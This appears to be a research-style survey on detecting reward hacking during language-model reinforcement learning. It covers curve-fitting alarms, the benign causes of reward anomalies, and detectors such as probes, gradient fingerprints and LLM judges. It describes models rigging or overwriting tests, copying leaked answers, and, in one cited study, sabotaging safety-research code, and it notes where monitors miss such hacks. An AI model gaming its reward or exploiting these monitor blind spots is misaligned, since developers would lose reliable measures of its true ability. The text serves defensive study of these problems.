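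The simulator's 11.3% error in the median onset is an average over eight recipes, one of which probably makes it misleadingly low. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both the simulator and the five real runs used for comparison had an error of exactly zero. Deng and colleagues record a run's last step as its onset if the run never reaches the 50% level, so most runs with this recipe probably never reached that level. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still well below the 26.9% for the five real runs.

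How often a model hacked before training did not reliably predict when the onset would come. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach it than models that hacked less. Sampling more answers per problem could bring the onset forward by giving the model more chances to discover the hack, as the calculation with the rare hack suggests. Putting easy problems first also tended to bring it forward. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems then pile up late in training, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. When they used the simulator to choose four better orderings of the problems, the real onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings.

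Two runs of one recipe can have the same honest learning curve but show a second rise in reward at different times. A baseline that averages several hacking runs would turn those rises into one gradual slope.

The published figures of these runs plot the hack share rather than the reward, so they do not show whether a second rise appeared. The hack share could also exaggerate the expected overshoot. Deng and colleagues count a correct answer as a hack if it also contains a rigged run_tests(), but that answer would have passed anyway, so the rigging adds nothing to the pass rate. They recorded the reward at every step and plan to release the data, which includes ten repeated runs for each of the eight recipes. Anyone could then fit S-curves to the rewards and check them against the labeled onsets without training a new model.

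### Several hacks at once

These experiments plant one loophole or a few, but commercial training may contain many. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 post by the AI company Anthropic as a sign that new hacks and loopholes can outpace developers' efforts to filter or fix them. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 study of Anthropic's production training by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research in unrelated settings. This makes missing a hack more serious, but it does not show what the reward curve looks like when a model starts hacking.

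Many hacks together could hide the second rise. In the earlier example, 40% of the problems can be passed only with a hack. If those problems are split into four equal groups, with starting hack probabilities of 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the midpoints of the groups range from t = 2.9 to t = 9.2. The pass rate still ends at 100% and true performance at 60%.

| t | Slope with one hack (points per unit of t) | Slope with four staggered hacks |
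|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

With one hack, the slope drops and then recovers, but with four it only falls, and the curve is a single long climb with no kink. The same three-point fit to the first four units of t forecasts an asymptote of 76% with four hacks, compared with 63% with one, so the reward eventually exceeds the forecast by 24 points instead of 37.

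A long climb like this resembles the slow approach to the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues measured for code, where the fitted exponent was only 1.09. Nothing suggests that their model was hacking, but a shallow curve on coding problems could come from either legitimate skills that take a long time to learn or loopholes that the model finds one after another.

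## What else makes a run overshoot or flatten early?

A run without reward hacking can depart from the fitted curve in nearly all the ways that a run with hacking does. A model may acquire a skill late, a new recipe may reach a higher ceiling than its reference runs did, and faults in the training software can halt or reverse progress. Regrading the same answers with a stricter verifier is the most widely useful check, but it does not settle every case.

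### Honest learning that leaves the curve

Sometimes a run departs from the fitted curve because the formula is wrong. The S-curve seems to have been wrong for the maths-only run in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, since that run followed the log-linear law more closely. Fitting both formulas and ignoring departures that lie between them avoids this kind of false alarm but misses small hacks.

A sudden jump is harder to handle. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming syntax for the puzzles, so the model could not have met solutions in pre-training. Before training, the model solved none of the problems in the family they studied, even with 128 attempts at each. An all-or-nothing reward taught it nothing, since every answer failed.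 Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, while the share of programs passing every test stayed below 1%.
2. The reward became 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

The first 400 steps of the second stage were flat, so a curve fitted to them would not have predicted the later rise. The run ended almost 100 points above that flat stretch, a far larger overshoot than in the arithmetic game where the model rewrote its tests.

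*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for training on a mixture of short and long tasks. After the model masters one length, it gets almost no reward on the next for a long time, and the few lucky guesses teach it little. Training on the shorter tasks keeps improving its internal features even after their reward has stopped rising, until it can solve the next length and the reward there rises fast. If the problems were split evenly among three lengths, the pass rate would pause near 33% and again near 67%, and a baseline fitted before the second rise would forecast 33%.

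The curve alone cannot distinguish these cases from hacking. In the earlier example of a second rise, an equally rare honest solution would produce the same curve as the hack.

Regrading can separate them, but the second verifier has to apply the same standard as the reward while closing its loopholes, for example by running hidden tests that the answer cannot edit. In the first stage of the Manufactoria run, a verifier that required answers to pass every test would have rejected almost all the answers that had earned credit, although the model was writing partly working programs and not cheating.

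### Recipes that beat their reference runs

A reference-run baseline goes out of date whenever someone improves the recipe. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, four changes moved the fitted asymptote by these amounts:

| Change | Asymptote before | Asymptote after | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 | 3.5 |
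| Batch of 2,048 answers instead of 512 | 0.605 | 0.645 | 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 0.710 | 10 |

A baseline built from three earlier runs has a margin of about 7.5 points and would flag the first and last changes. With ten runs, the margin shrinks to 3.6 points, and the baseline would also flag the larger batch.

Numerical precision matters because the GPUs that generate answers run different software from the GPUs that update the model. Given the same model and text, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the next token, a problem called *training-inference mismatch*. The update multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, so small numerical errors distort what the model learns. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, reduces this mismatch.

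The same arithmetic fix did much less in the finished ScaleRL recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed it, the asymptote of the 8-billion-parameter model stayed within the two-point error margin. They still found that it helped Scout and gave large gains with GRPO-type losses. The gain depends on the rest of the recipe, so a monitor cannot correct an old baseline by adding nine points for the fix.

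Other engineering changes could move the ceiling in the same way. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several remedies for the numerical part of the mismatch, including training in a different 16-bit number format and using arithmetic whose results do not depend on batch size. A developer might consider any of these routine and not tell whoever maintains the baseline.

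To check for a recipe effect, a developer can undo the change in a second run and see whether the departure disappears. Regrading the existing answers with a stricter verifier takes less compute. Suppose the forecast is 61%, the new run reaches 70%, and the stricter verifier accepted 98% of the passing answers in the reference runs. If it also accepts 98% of the new run's passing answers, the strict pass rate has risen from about 60% to 69%, and the improvement is probably real. If it accepts only 85%, the strict pass rate is still about 60%, and the whole overshoot consists of answers that the stricter verifier rejects.

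Answer length is a weaker clue. A run that benefits from a higher length limit should produce longer answers, whereas a model that overwrites a test or copies a leaked answer has little need to reason at length. An overshoot would therefore look more suspicious if answers were getting shorter rather than longer. Nobody appears to have tested this rule, and a model could reason at length even when it hacks.

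### Leaked problems and the search for contamination

A model may also have seen the test problems before reinforcement learning began. It would then start with a higher pass rate on them and learn them faster. In the simple model of training used for the hacking curves, a problem that starts with a 60% pass probability reaches 90% in half the training time of one that starts at 20%. Khatri and colleagues removed AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 from their supervised fine-tuning data, but pre-training text can contain problems too. A stricter verifier would not help because a memorised answer is correct. Testing on newly written problems of the same kind can reveal this, because the early advantage should vanish on them.

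The nearest established relative of the hacking proposal looks for this sort of leak. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of finished language models and fitted S-curves to them. Each point is a different model, and the horizontal axis shows the compute spent on pre-training, not on reinforcement learning. The curve estimates a *capability boundary*, the score that 98% of models with that much compute should not exceed:

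q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y0 is the lower level, y0 + L is the upper level, and a and β set the curve's position and steepness. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud of points.

Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary on models released in the next period. For four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, more newer models than intended lay above the curve. They interpret this as a moving frontier and warn that a new kind of recipe could shift the boundary at fixed compute. They do not treat the excess as a sign of cheating.

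For contamination they used a different test, which never measures a model's distance from its compute curve. It compares scores on two maths benchmarks. AIME 2025 became public in February 2025, so only models released later could have trained on its problems. All the models came after the older MATH-500, so leaks from it could have affected any of them. The test fits

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

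where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive γ means that later models score higher on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 results predict. For example, γ = 0.5 would lift a predicted score of 50% to 62%.

The S-curve is only the reason to expect a straight line between the two logits. If both scores follow S-curves from 0 to 1 in log compute, each logit is linear in log compute, so the two logits are linear in each other. The argument weakens if a benchmark score levels off below 100%, as scores in reinforcement learning runs usually do, because its logit then flattens too.

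With 90 models, the estimated shift was positive, but a gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time if no shift existed (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of contamination but could not rule out a modest amount. Even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because later models had newer training methods as well as access to the problems, and those methods may have helped more on AIME than on MATH-500.

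They also describe one outlier, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 0.48 on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base reached 0.08. They reason that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement, so an isolated spike may reflect overfitting or leakage, though they did not verify the cause. The argument does not carry over well to reward hacking, because every run that uses a flawed verifier can exploit the same loophole.

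A monitor could predict the pass rate under the training verifier from the pass rate under a stricter one, then look for a shift in that relationship after the suspected onset of reward hacking. Nobody appears to have tested this on reinforcement learning runs. It would require the stricter verifier throughout training, which would make the compute curve less important.

### Plateaus, declines and collapses

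Researchers have documented many plateaus and declines that hacking didn't cause, so an early plateau is a reason to check the training setup for faults before looking for hacks.

Answers that run past the length limit are a common cause. Khatri and colleagues found that with 768 answers per batch, training typically became unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, and did not recover without intervention. Their early baseline failed this way after about 3,500 GPU-hours, well before the GRPO run modeled on DeepSeek's recipe did. In the stable ScaleRL runs of the same model, the truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training, and on Scout it stayed below 2%.

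Truncation also lowers the measured score directly. If 12% of answers are cut off before the final result, and 60% of those would otherwise have passed, the pass rate falls by about seven points. The loss would be smaller if the truncated answers were mostly to problems the model could not solve anyway.

Khatri and colleagues attribute the instability to a smaller effective batch, since truncated answers no longer count. A run with 2,048 answers per batch stayed stable when truncation approached 7%, which left about 1,900 usable answers. But the smaller batch is probably not the whole explanation, because losing 15% of 768 answers still leaves about 650, and a ScaleRL run with only 512 answers per batch reached an asymptote of 0.605.

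The truncation rate is easy to log, and they recommend watching it as a warning signal. If the pass rate among completed answers keeps rising along the forecast while the overall pass rate stalls, truncation explains the plateau. A penalty for long answers can also stall the training reward. In the version they tried, a correct answer of 13,000 tokens loses 0.5 of its reward and one of 14,000 tokens loses 1, so the average reward can flatten while accuracy improves.

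Badly chosen settings can lower a run's asymptote. GRPO and its variant DAPO limit, or *clip*, how much one update gains from making a token more likely. The original methods set this clipping threshold at 0.2 and 0.28. When Khatri and colleagues raised it in DAPO, the fitted asymptote rose to a peak and then fell. A run with a poor threshold can therefore level off below its baseline without any reward hacking. The CISPO loss, which ScaleRL uses, was much less sensitive, and thresholds of 4, 5 and 8 gave similar results. A short run at another threshold would show whether the setting is responsible.

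#### When the two engines disagree

Training-inference mismatch can also turn a rising run into a falling one. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, software that generates answers with exactly the same token probabilities as the training software. In ordinary systems, the probabilities differ because the generation and training software use different implementations and add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the result because computers round each sum.

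The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used generation engine, keeping everything else the same. With vLLM, training reward improved at first, then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the score on AIME 2024 dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

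In this comparison, the reward and the separate benchmark fell together. This helps distinguish the fault from hacking, since a successful hack raises the reward. But if a developer had used the vLLM run as a reference and later fixed the mismatch, the new run would have overshot even the old run's best reward by about 18 points without any hacking.

The mismatch took two other forms in GRPO training of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. When the training software recalculated the probabilities of the sampled tokens, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. When it used the probabilities recorded during generation, reward dropped to about 0.4 but did not collapse. The run with VeXact stayed near 0.93. Someone who saw only the drop to 0.4 could easily think the model had settled on a hack that works on some problems.

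Standard diagnostics can miss the fault. In the recalculating run, estimates of how far each update moved the model stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although reward was already falling. The two engines' probabilities differed little on average, but the largest differences reached about 1.0 in log probability, a factor of 2.7. This comparison shows that a mismatch exists, but not that it caused the decline. The decisive check is a second run with matched engines.

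Lowering the learning rate may be an easier test for training-inference mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates suppress it. Its schedule, which halves the learning rate at regular intervals down to a minimum, stabilised runs that might otherwise have collapsed. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* treats the engines' numerical error as roughly constant and separates it from a part of the mismatch that changes as the model trains, so the two accounts are compatible. If a declining run recovers at a lower learning rate, mismatch becomes a more likely explanation than hacking. Recovery would not rule out hacking, since a lower rate could also slow the spread of a hack.

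#### Sudden drops and early stalls

Some collapses have no known cause. Khatri and colleagues used GSPO, a loss that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens, and several runs diverged partway through training. They looked for programming errors and found none. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model recovered when they restarted it from a checkpoint saved before the drop. With Scout, the instability returned after repeated restarts.

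A successful restart suggests that the drop depended on the particular answers sampled. A failed restart does not imply hacking, as Scout shows. Restarts are also a poor test for an overshoot. If the saved copy often hacks, the hacking will continue, and if it predates the hacking, the model may rediscover the hack. Repeating the whole run with another random seed has the same limitation, because a fault in the recipe and a flaw in the verifier can both recur.

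If a run stalls in the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which the fitting procedure discards, continuing the run and refitting from a later start should show whether the stall was temporary.

### When a second benchmark misleads

A pass rate that rises while scores on a separate evaluation stay flat or fall is a warning sign of hacking, but runs without hacking can show the same pattern. When Khatri and colleagues trained with smaller batches, scores on other benchmarks stagnated early while the held-out pass rate kept improving. Nothing in their account suggests hacking, and larger batches avoided the stagnation.

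Training can also make a model forget other skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reinforcement learning on maths raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 75.5% to 87.4% on MATH500. It also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 66.2% to 59.6%, and on a tool-use benchmark from 30.9% to 22.7%. A monitor that relied on either IFEval or the tool-use benchmark would have flagged a run that was improving at its task. A safer comparison keeps the problems and answers fixed and changes only the verifier.

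The table pairs each cause with a check. The checks for recipe changes, truncation, mismatch and sudden drops draw on published experiments, but none of those experiments was designed to distinguish the cause from hacking. The other checks are suggestions.

| Cause | Shape of the departure | Distinguishing check |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear growth | Slow, steady rise past the forecast asymptote | Fit a log-linear curve as well, and regrade the answers |
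| Skill learned late | Long flat stretch, then a steep rise | Regrade with hidden tests, and read newly passing answers |
| More precise arithmetic | Higher asymptote on some recipes, little change on others | Undo the change in a second run |
| Longer answers or larger batches | Slower start, then an asymptote 3.5 to 4 points higher | Compare settings and answer lengths with the reference runs |
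| Leaked test problems | High starting score and fast early gains | Test on newly written problems |
| Truncated answers | Stall or decline | Log the truncation rate, and score completed answers separately |
| Poor clipping threshold | Lower asymptote | Try another threshold in a short run |
| Training-inference mismatch | Decline, sometimes to zero, in both reward and benchmarks | Rerun with matched engines |
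| Unstable loss function | Abrupt drop partway through | Restart from a saved copy, though a failed restart proves little |
| Early instability | Brief stall or jump in the first 1,500 GPU-hours | Continue the run and refit from a later start |
| Small batch | Pass rate rises while other benchmarks stall | Regrade the held-out answers |
| Reward hacking, for comparison | Second rise, lasting overshoot, or no visible departure | A verifier without the loophole rejects a growing share of passes |

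## How well could the fit work as an alarm for reward hacking?

No published study appears to have tested whether departures from a fitted compute curve reveal reward hacking. Work on reward anomalies, learning-curve extrapolation, change-point detection and exploit discovery relies on other signals. The alarm is therefore still a proposal, and the error rates below are illustrative assumptions.

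Using the fit as an alarm resembles change-point detection, a branch of statistics that looks for the moment when a series starts to behave differently. Earlier researchers used moving averages of reward to detect changes in traffic conditions around a traffic-control system. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that noisy rewards make such detectors slower and less stable. These methods look for changes in the environment, but in reward hacking the model's behaviour changes while the environment stays the same.

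The closest published test comes from Wang and colleagues' study of rewards based on written rubrics. Their language-model agent reads a training log containing prompts, answers, rubrics and the flawed score, and estimates when hacking began. Across six hacked runs, the better of its two versions was off by an average of 20 steps. They also tried a simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and its average error on the others was 72 steps. When they also gave it each answer's score, it missed the same three runs and its average error on the others rose to 100 steps.

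This is only weak evidence against a curve-based alarm, because the simple monitor was given 48 scattered scores and no forecast to compare them with. The test also didn't measure false alarms, since all six runs contained hacking. And the agent read each log after the run had finished, too late to stop the training.

### A procedure in six steps

A developer could build the alarm as follows:

1. Choose the metric. The training verifier grades answers to a fixed set of held-out problems. A stricter verifier would reject the hacks and so hide the overshoot.
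2. Write down the formula, the unit of compute and the fitting window before the run starts.
3. Fit the curve when the window closes, then leave it alone. A curve refitted after every measurement would follow a hack upwards.
4. Apply the same procedure to clean runs of the same recipe and record how far they stray from their own forecasts.
5. Raise the alarm only if the departure lasts, for example if the average of five successive departures exceeds the limit set in step 4.
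6. Read a sample of the accepted answers and rule out harmless causes before concluding that the model is hacking.

The second step matters because the S-curve and the log-linear law can agree inside the fitting window and then diverge, so a developer who chose the formula after seeing the whole run could make a departure from the fit appear or disappear. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* notes that the plateau usually emerges late, after most groups with limited compute would have to stop. Runs that stop earlier don't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling, so they can't show an overshoot. A developer could still check whether they rise above a log-linear forecast.

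The fifth step makes the alarm slow. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate every 100 training steps, so five measurements span at least 400, while most of the hacks that Wang and colleagues planted spread widely within 100 steps of their onset. Smaller, more frequent measurements would help. Grading 1,600 answers every 10 training steps takes as much computing as grading 16,000 every 100, and in either case the monitor generates about a fifth as many answers as training does. The standard error of one measurement rises from 0.4 to about 1.25 percentage points, but the average of five has a standard error of about 0.6 points and covers only 40 training steps.

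The sixth step need not take long. Suppose the forecast pass rate is 60%, the measured rate is 63%, and hacks account for the whole difference. Of 16,000 answers, 10,080 pass, and 480 of those are hacks. Someone who reads 60 passing answers at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack. This assumes that the reader can recognise a hack, which is not always true, because a model that copies a leaked answer may write plausible working around it.

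### Checking the same run many times

Khatri and colleagues' longest run lasted 7,400 steps, which gives about 75 measurements. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a measurement falls outside a 95% interval, and the measurements are independent. A clean run would stay inside all 75 intervals with probability 0.95^75, or about 2%, so about 98% of clean runs would have at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false alarm among the checks. If the developer accepts a 5% chance over a run with 75 checks, each check gets 0.067%, and the threshold rises from 1.96 standard deviations to 3.4. This works even if the measurements are correlated, but it needs a good estimate of the standard deviation. With only three clean runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correction widens the interval from ±7.5 points to ±67, too wide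 for any real overshoot to exceed. With ten runs, it widens the interval from ±3.6 points to about ±8.

A better method reduces each clean run to one number, the largest five-measurement average of its departure from the fitted curve after the fitting window. The alarm threshold is the highest of these numbers. If a new run is clean and comparable to the n reference runs, it is as likely as any of them to have the highest number. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is therefore 1/(n + 1), no matter how often the developer checks or how correlated the measurements are.

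| Clean reference runs | Chance of a false alarm in a clean run | Compute at 16,000 GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48,000 GPU-hours |
| 9 | 10% | 144,000 GPU-hours |
| 19 | 5% | 304,000 GPU-hours |
| 99 | 1% | 1,584,000 GPU-hours |

Few developers would pay for nineteen full-size reference runs, because the runs would take about three quarters of the compute that Khatri and colleagues used for their entire study. Runs of a smaller model would take less compute, but nobody has shown that they depart from their fitted curves by as much as full-size runs do.

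Another option is CUSUM, a classical method that adds up small departures until they amount to strong evidence. Let z be the latest departure divided by the standard deviation of departures in clean runs. After each measurement, the running total S changes according to

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 5. In a clean run z averages zero, so S tends to fall back to zero. A lasting departure of two standard deviations adds 1.5 each time, so S goes through 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 and triggers the alarm at the fourth measurement. With independent measurements, the rule would raise a false alarm in about 8% of clean runs with 75 measurements. Real departures are correlated, so the true rate would be higher, and a developer would have to set the limit using clean runs.

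### How many alarms would be real

Even a good alarm can be wrong more often than right if few runs hack. Suppose 10% of runs hack, the alarm catches 70% of them, and 10% of clean runs also trigger it. Of 1,000 runs, 100 hack and 70 of these set off the alarm. The 900 clean runs produce 90 false alarms, so only 70 of the 160 alarms, or 44%, are real.

The result depends heavily on the two rates that nobody has measured. The table keeps the catch rate at 70%.

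| Runs that hack | Clean runs that trigger the alarm | Alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 112 | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 160 | 44% |
| 10% | 5% | 115 | 61% |
| 10% | 1% | 79 | 89% |
| 50% | 10% | 400 | 88% |

A 44% chance of hacking is useful because it is more than four times the 10% chance before the alarm. It justifies reading some answers but not stopping a run. The lack of an alarm is also informative, since only 30 of the 840 runs without one, or 3.6%, would be hacking.

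However, the alarm must also save enough work to justify using it. Checking 60 answers after each of the 160 alarms means reading 9,600 answers, while checking 60 from every run, with no alarm, means reading 60,000. Reading 60,000 answers is a lot of work for people but not for a language model. The fitted curve is most valuable where reading is slow or unreliable, so its main competitors are methods that examine the model's behaviour directly.

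### Probing what the model knows

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a capability, which they call PRIME, that a model learns before it hacks regularly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a weak set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They measured the true score with a complete set of tests that was hidden from training.

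At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same stored solutions, which passed the weak tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might exploit them. Two language-model judges rated each reply from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three ratings were at least 4.

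The PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. Sustained hacking was defined as a hack share of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack share could predict. Among 200 checkpoints from before the onset, those with a hack share below 5% but a high score reached an average hack share of 37% after 20 more steps, compared with 25% for those with a hack share of 15% to 30% but a low score.

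No alarm based on the pass rate could give this much warning, because hacking affects the pass rate only once hacks earn reward. However, the 40-step lead comes from averaged runs with planted loopholes, and Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. An alarm would need a threshold fixed in advance and a count of the clean runs that cross it.

The method also requires a lot of information in advance, including examples of successful hacks and a complete test suite to confirm them. A developer who has the complete suite could often train on it instead, but that would not remove the model's ability to hack. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests at about step 180, the hack share fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the weak tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps. A curve-based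 alarm would probably have indicated that the model had recovered while the complete tests were in use.

### Reading gradients, activations and transcripts

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* uses gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely. The idea is that hacked and honest answers would change the model in different ways, even when their text looks alike. The method has four steps:

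1. Choose the five layers in which the model transforms its internal representation the most, and attach small sets of trainable parameters to them.
2. Calculate the gradient of each answer for those parameters only, and compress it into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Read the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group, label one group as hacking, and score every other answer by its distance from the two centres.

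Gradient fingerprints had an F1 score of around 80% on logic and programming tasks. The F1 score combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. A language model that read the written reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. On maths problems with leaked answers, the fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints, while the language model scored at most 43% in the early steps.

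These results cover the cases most likely to fool someone who reads the answers after an alarm. The method needs no list of hacks, but it needs access to the model's parameters, a gradient calculation for each answer, and a reader who can label 32 examples. In the experiments, strong language models did this labeling. The method worked less well when more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. The algorithm also always produces two groups, so in a run without hacking the reader would have to be willing to label both as honest.

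*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) uses a classifier to detect reward hacking from a model's internal activations while it writes. The classifier learned from two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on reward-hacking examples and one on ordinary instructions. On versions fine-tuned on mixtures of the two kinds of data, it had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 against GPT-4o's judgments. The classifier needs examples of hacking in advance. The test models were fine-tuned on fixed data, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier would work during reinforcement learning.

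Language models can also judge transcripts without special training. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 transcripts from six public datasets. They report AUROCs from 0.817 to 0.962, where AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean answer. At a common threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean transcripts, Qwen 3.5 Flash 3.5%, and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%.

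The base-rate problem also applies to individual answers if a developer uses one of these judges in training. If 1% of answers are hacks, and a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest, only 29% of its flags are correct. The developer could still track the flag rate over time. A model that never hacks would be flagged at a roughly constant 2.2%, so a rise to 5% would stand out without a forecast of how fast the model should learn. This might be easier than forecasting the pass rate, though a change in the style of legitimate answers could also move the flag rate.

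The four strongest judges tested on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of agents doing multi-step work with tools than on the other four, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the two datasets also differ from the others in task, length and type of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

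### Counting hacks before training starts

If a developer already knows what a hack looks like, counting how often it appears in the starting model's answers may show how soon it will spread. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest. The reward included a bonus for one particular word, which the model's instructions didn't mention. Each run lasted 100 steps.

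| Rewarded word | Share of answers containing it before training | Steps until half of answers contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concluded that no hack is rare enough to be safe. When a hack's starting share was above about 1%, each doubling of that share made the hack take over three to five steps sooner. Below that, the relationship is hard to measure. The published shares are all multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared once in 640 answers and "copper" twice. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.01% to about 0.9%.

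This agrees poorly with the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, where a higher starting hack rate did not reliably bring an earlier onset. But Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, while Deng and colleagues also compared different starting models. A starting count may therefore be better for ranking hacks within one recipe than for predicting when a given run will start hacking.

In a second set of experiments, the model had to follow writing rules, and a hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver". When the rules were almost impossible to satisfy together, half of the answers contained the word by step 38. When the only rule was so easy that the model always passed it, reaching half took 47 steps. In two settings where the model could improve gradually, it took 58 and 77 steps. Prime Intellect's explanation is that a hack spreads fastest when the model has little left to learn from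 the honest part of the reward.

If this also holds for larger models, many hacks should take off after the honest curve has flattened. That would help a curve-based alarm, because its forecast is most precise at that point. However, the alarm would fail on the nearly impossible task in the same experiments, because the honest reward stayed close to zero and there was no honest curve to fit.

Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden bonus among answers peaked within two steps of the takeover. The peak came too late for a warning, since 34% to 58% of answers already contained the word by then. A run cost $0.64 and took less than 30 minutes, so other researchers could easily repeat the experiments with several seeds.

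The table compares the signals. The costs are qualitative because the studies measured compute in different ways or not at all.

| Signal | What the developer needs beforehand | Main running cost | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | Clean runs of the same recipe | Grading held-out answers | None for hacking |
| PRIME score, Beigi and colleagues | Known hacks and a complete test suite | Probe replies and two judges at each checkpoint | Led sustained hacking by about 40 steps |
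| Gradient fingerprints | Model parameters and a reader for 32 answers | One gradient calculation per answer | F1 around 80% on logic and programming |
| Language-model judge, Quan and colleagues | A general description of hacking | One judge call per answer | AUROC of 0.817 to 0.962, with lower accuracy on tool use |
| Starting hack rate, Prime Intellect | The exact hack to count | A few hundred answers before training | Broadly predicted which planted words spread fastest |
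| Log-reading agent, Wang and colleagues | A finished training log with rubrics | A long session with a capable model | Average error of 20 steps on six hacked runs |

The fitted curve is the only signal in the table that does not require anyone to recognise a hack, either in advance or when reading answers. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that monitoring known artifacts one at a time is unsustainable and that single-number metrics have blind spots. The fitted curve avoids the first problem but not the second, since a hack used only on tasks the model would have passed honestly leaves the pass rate unchanged. Using the alarm could even make such hacks more common, because a developer who discards every run that overshoots the curve keeps the hacking runs that stay on it.

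### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive test needs runs of the same recipe with the loophole open and closed, and a true score that is not used in training. The arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues has such a score and includes one clean comparison run, but a test needs many. The coding environments of Deng and colleagues would suit a larger test. Their 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, an average of 28 each.

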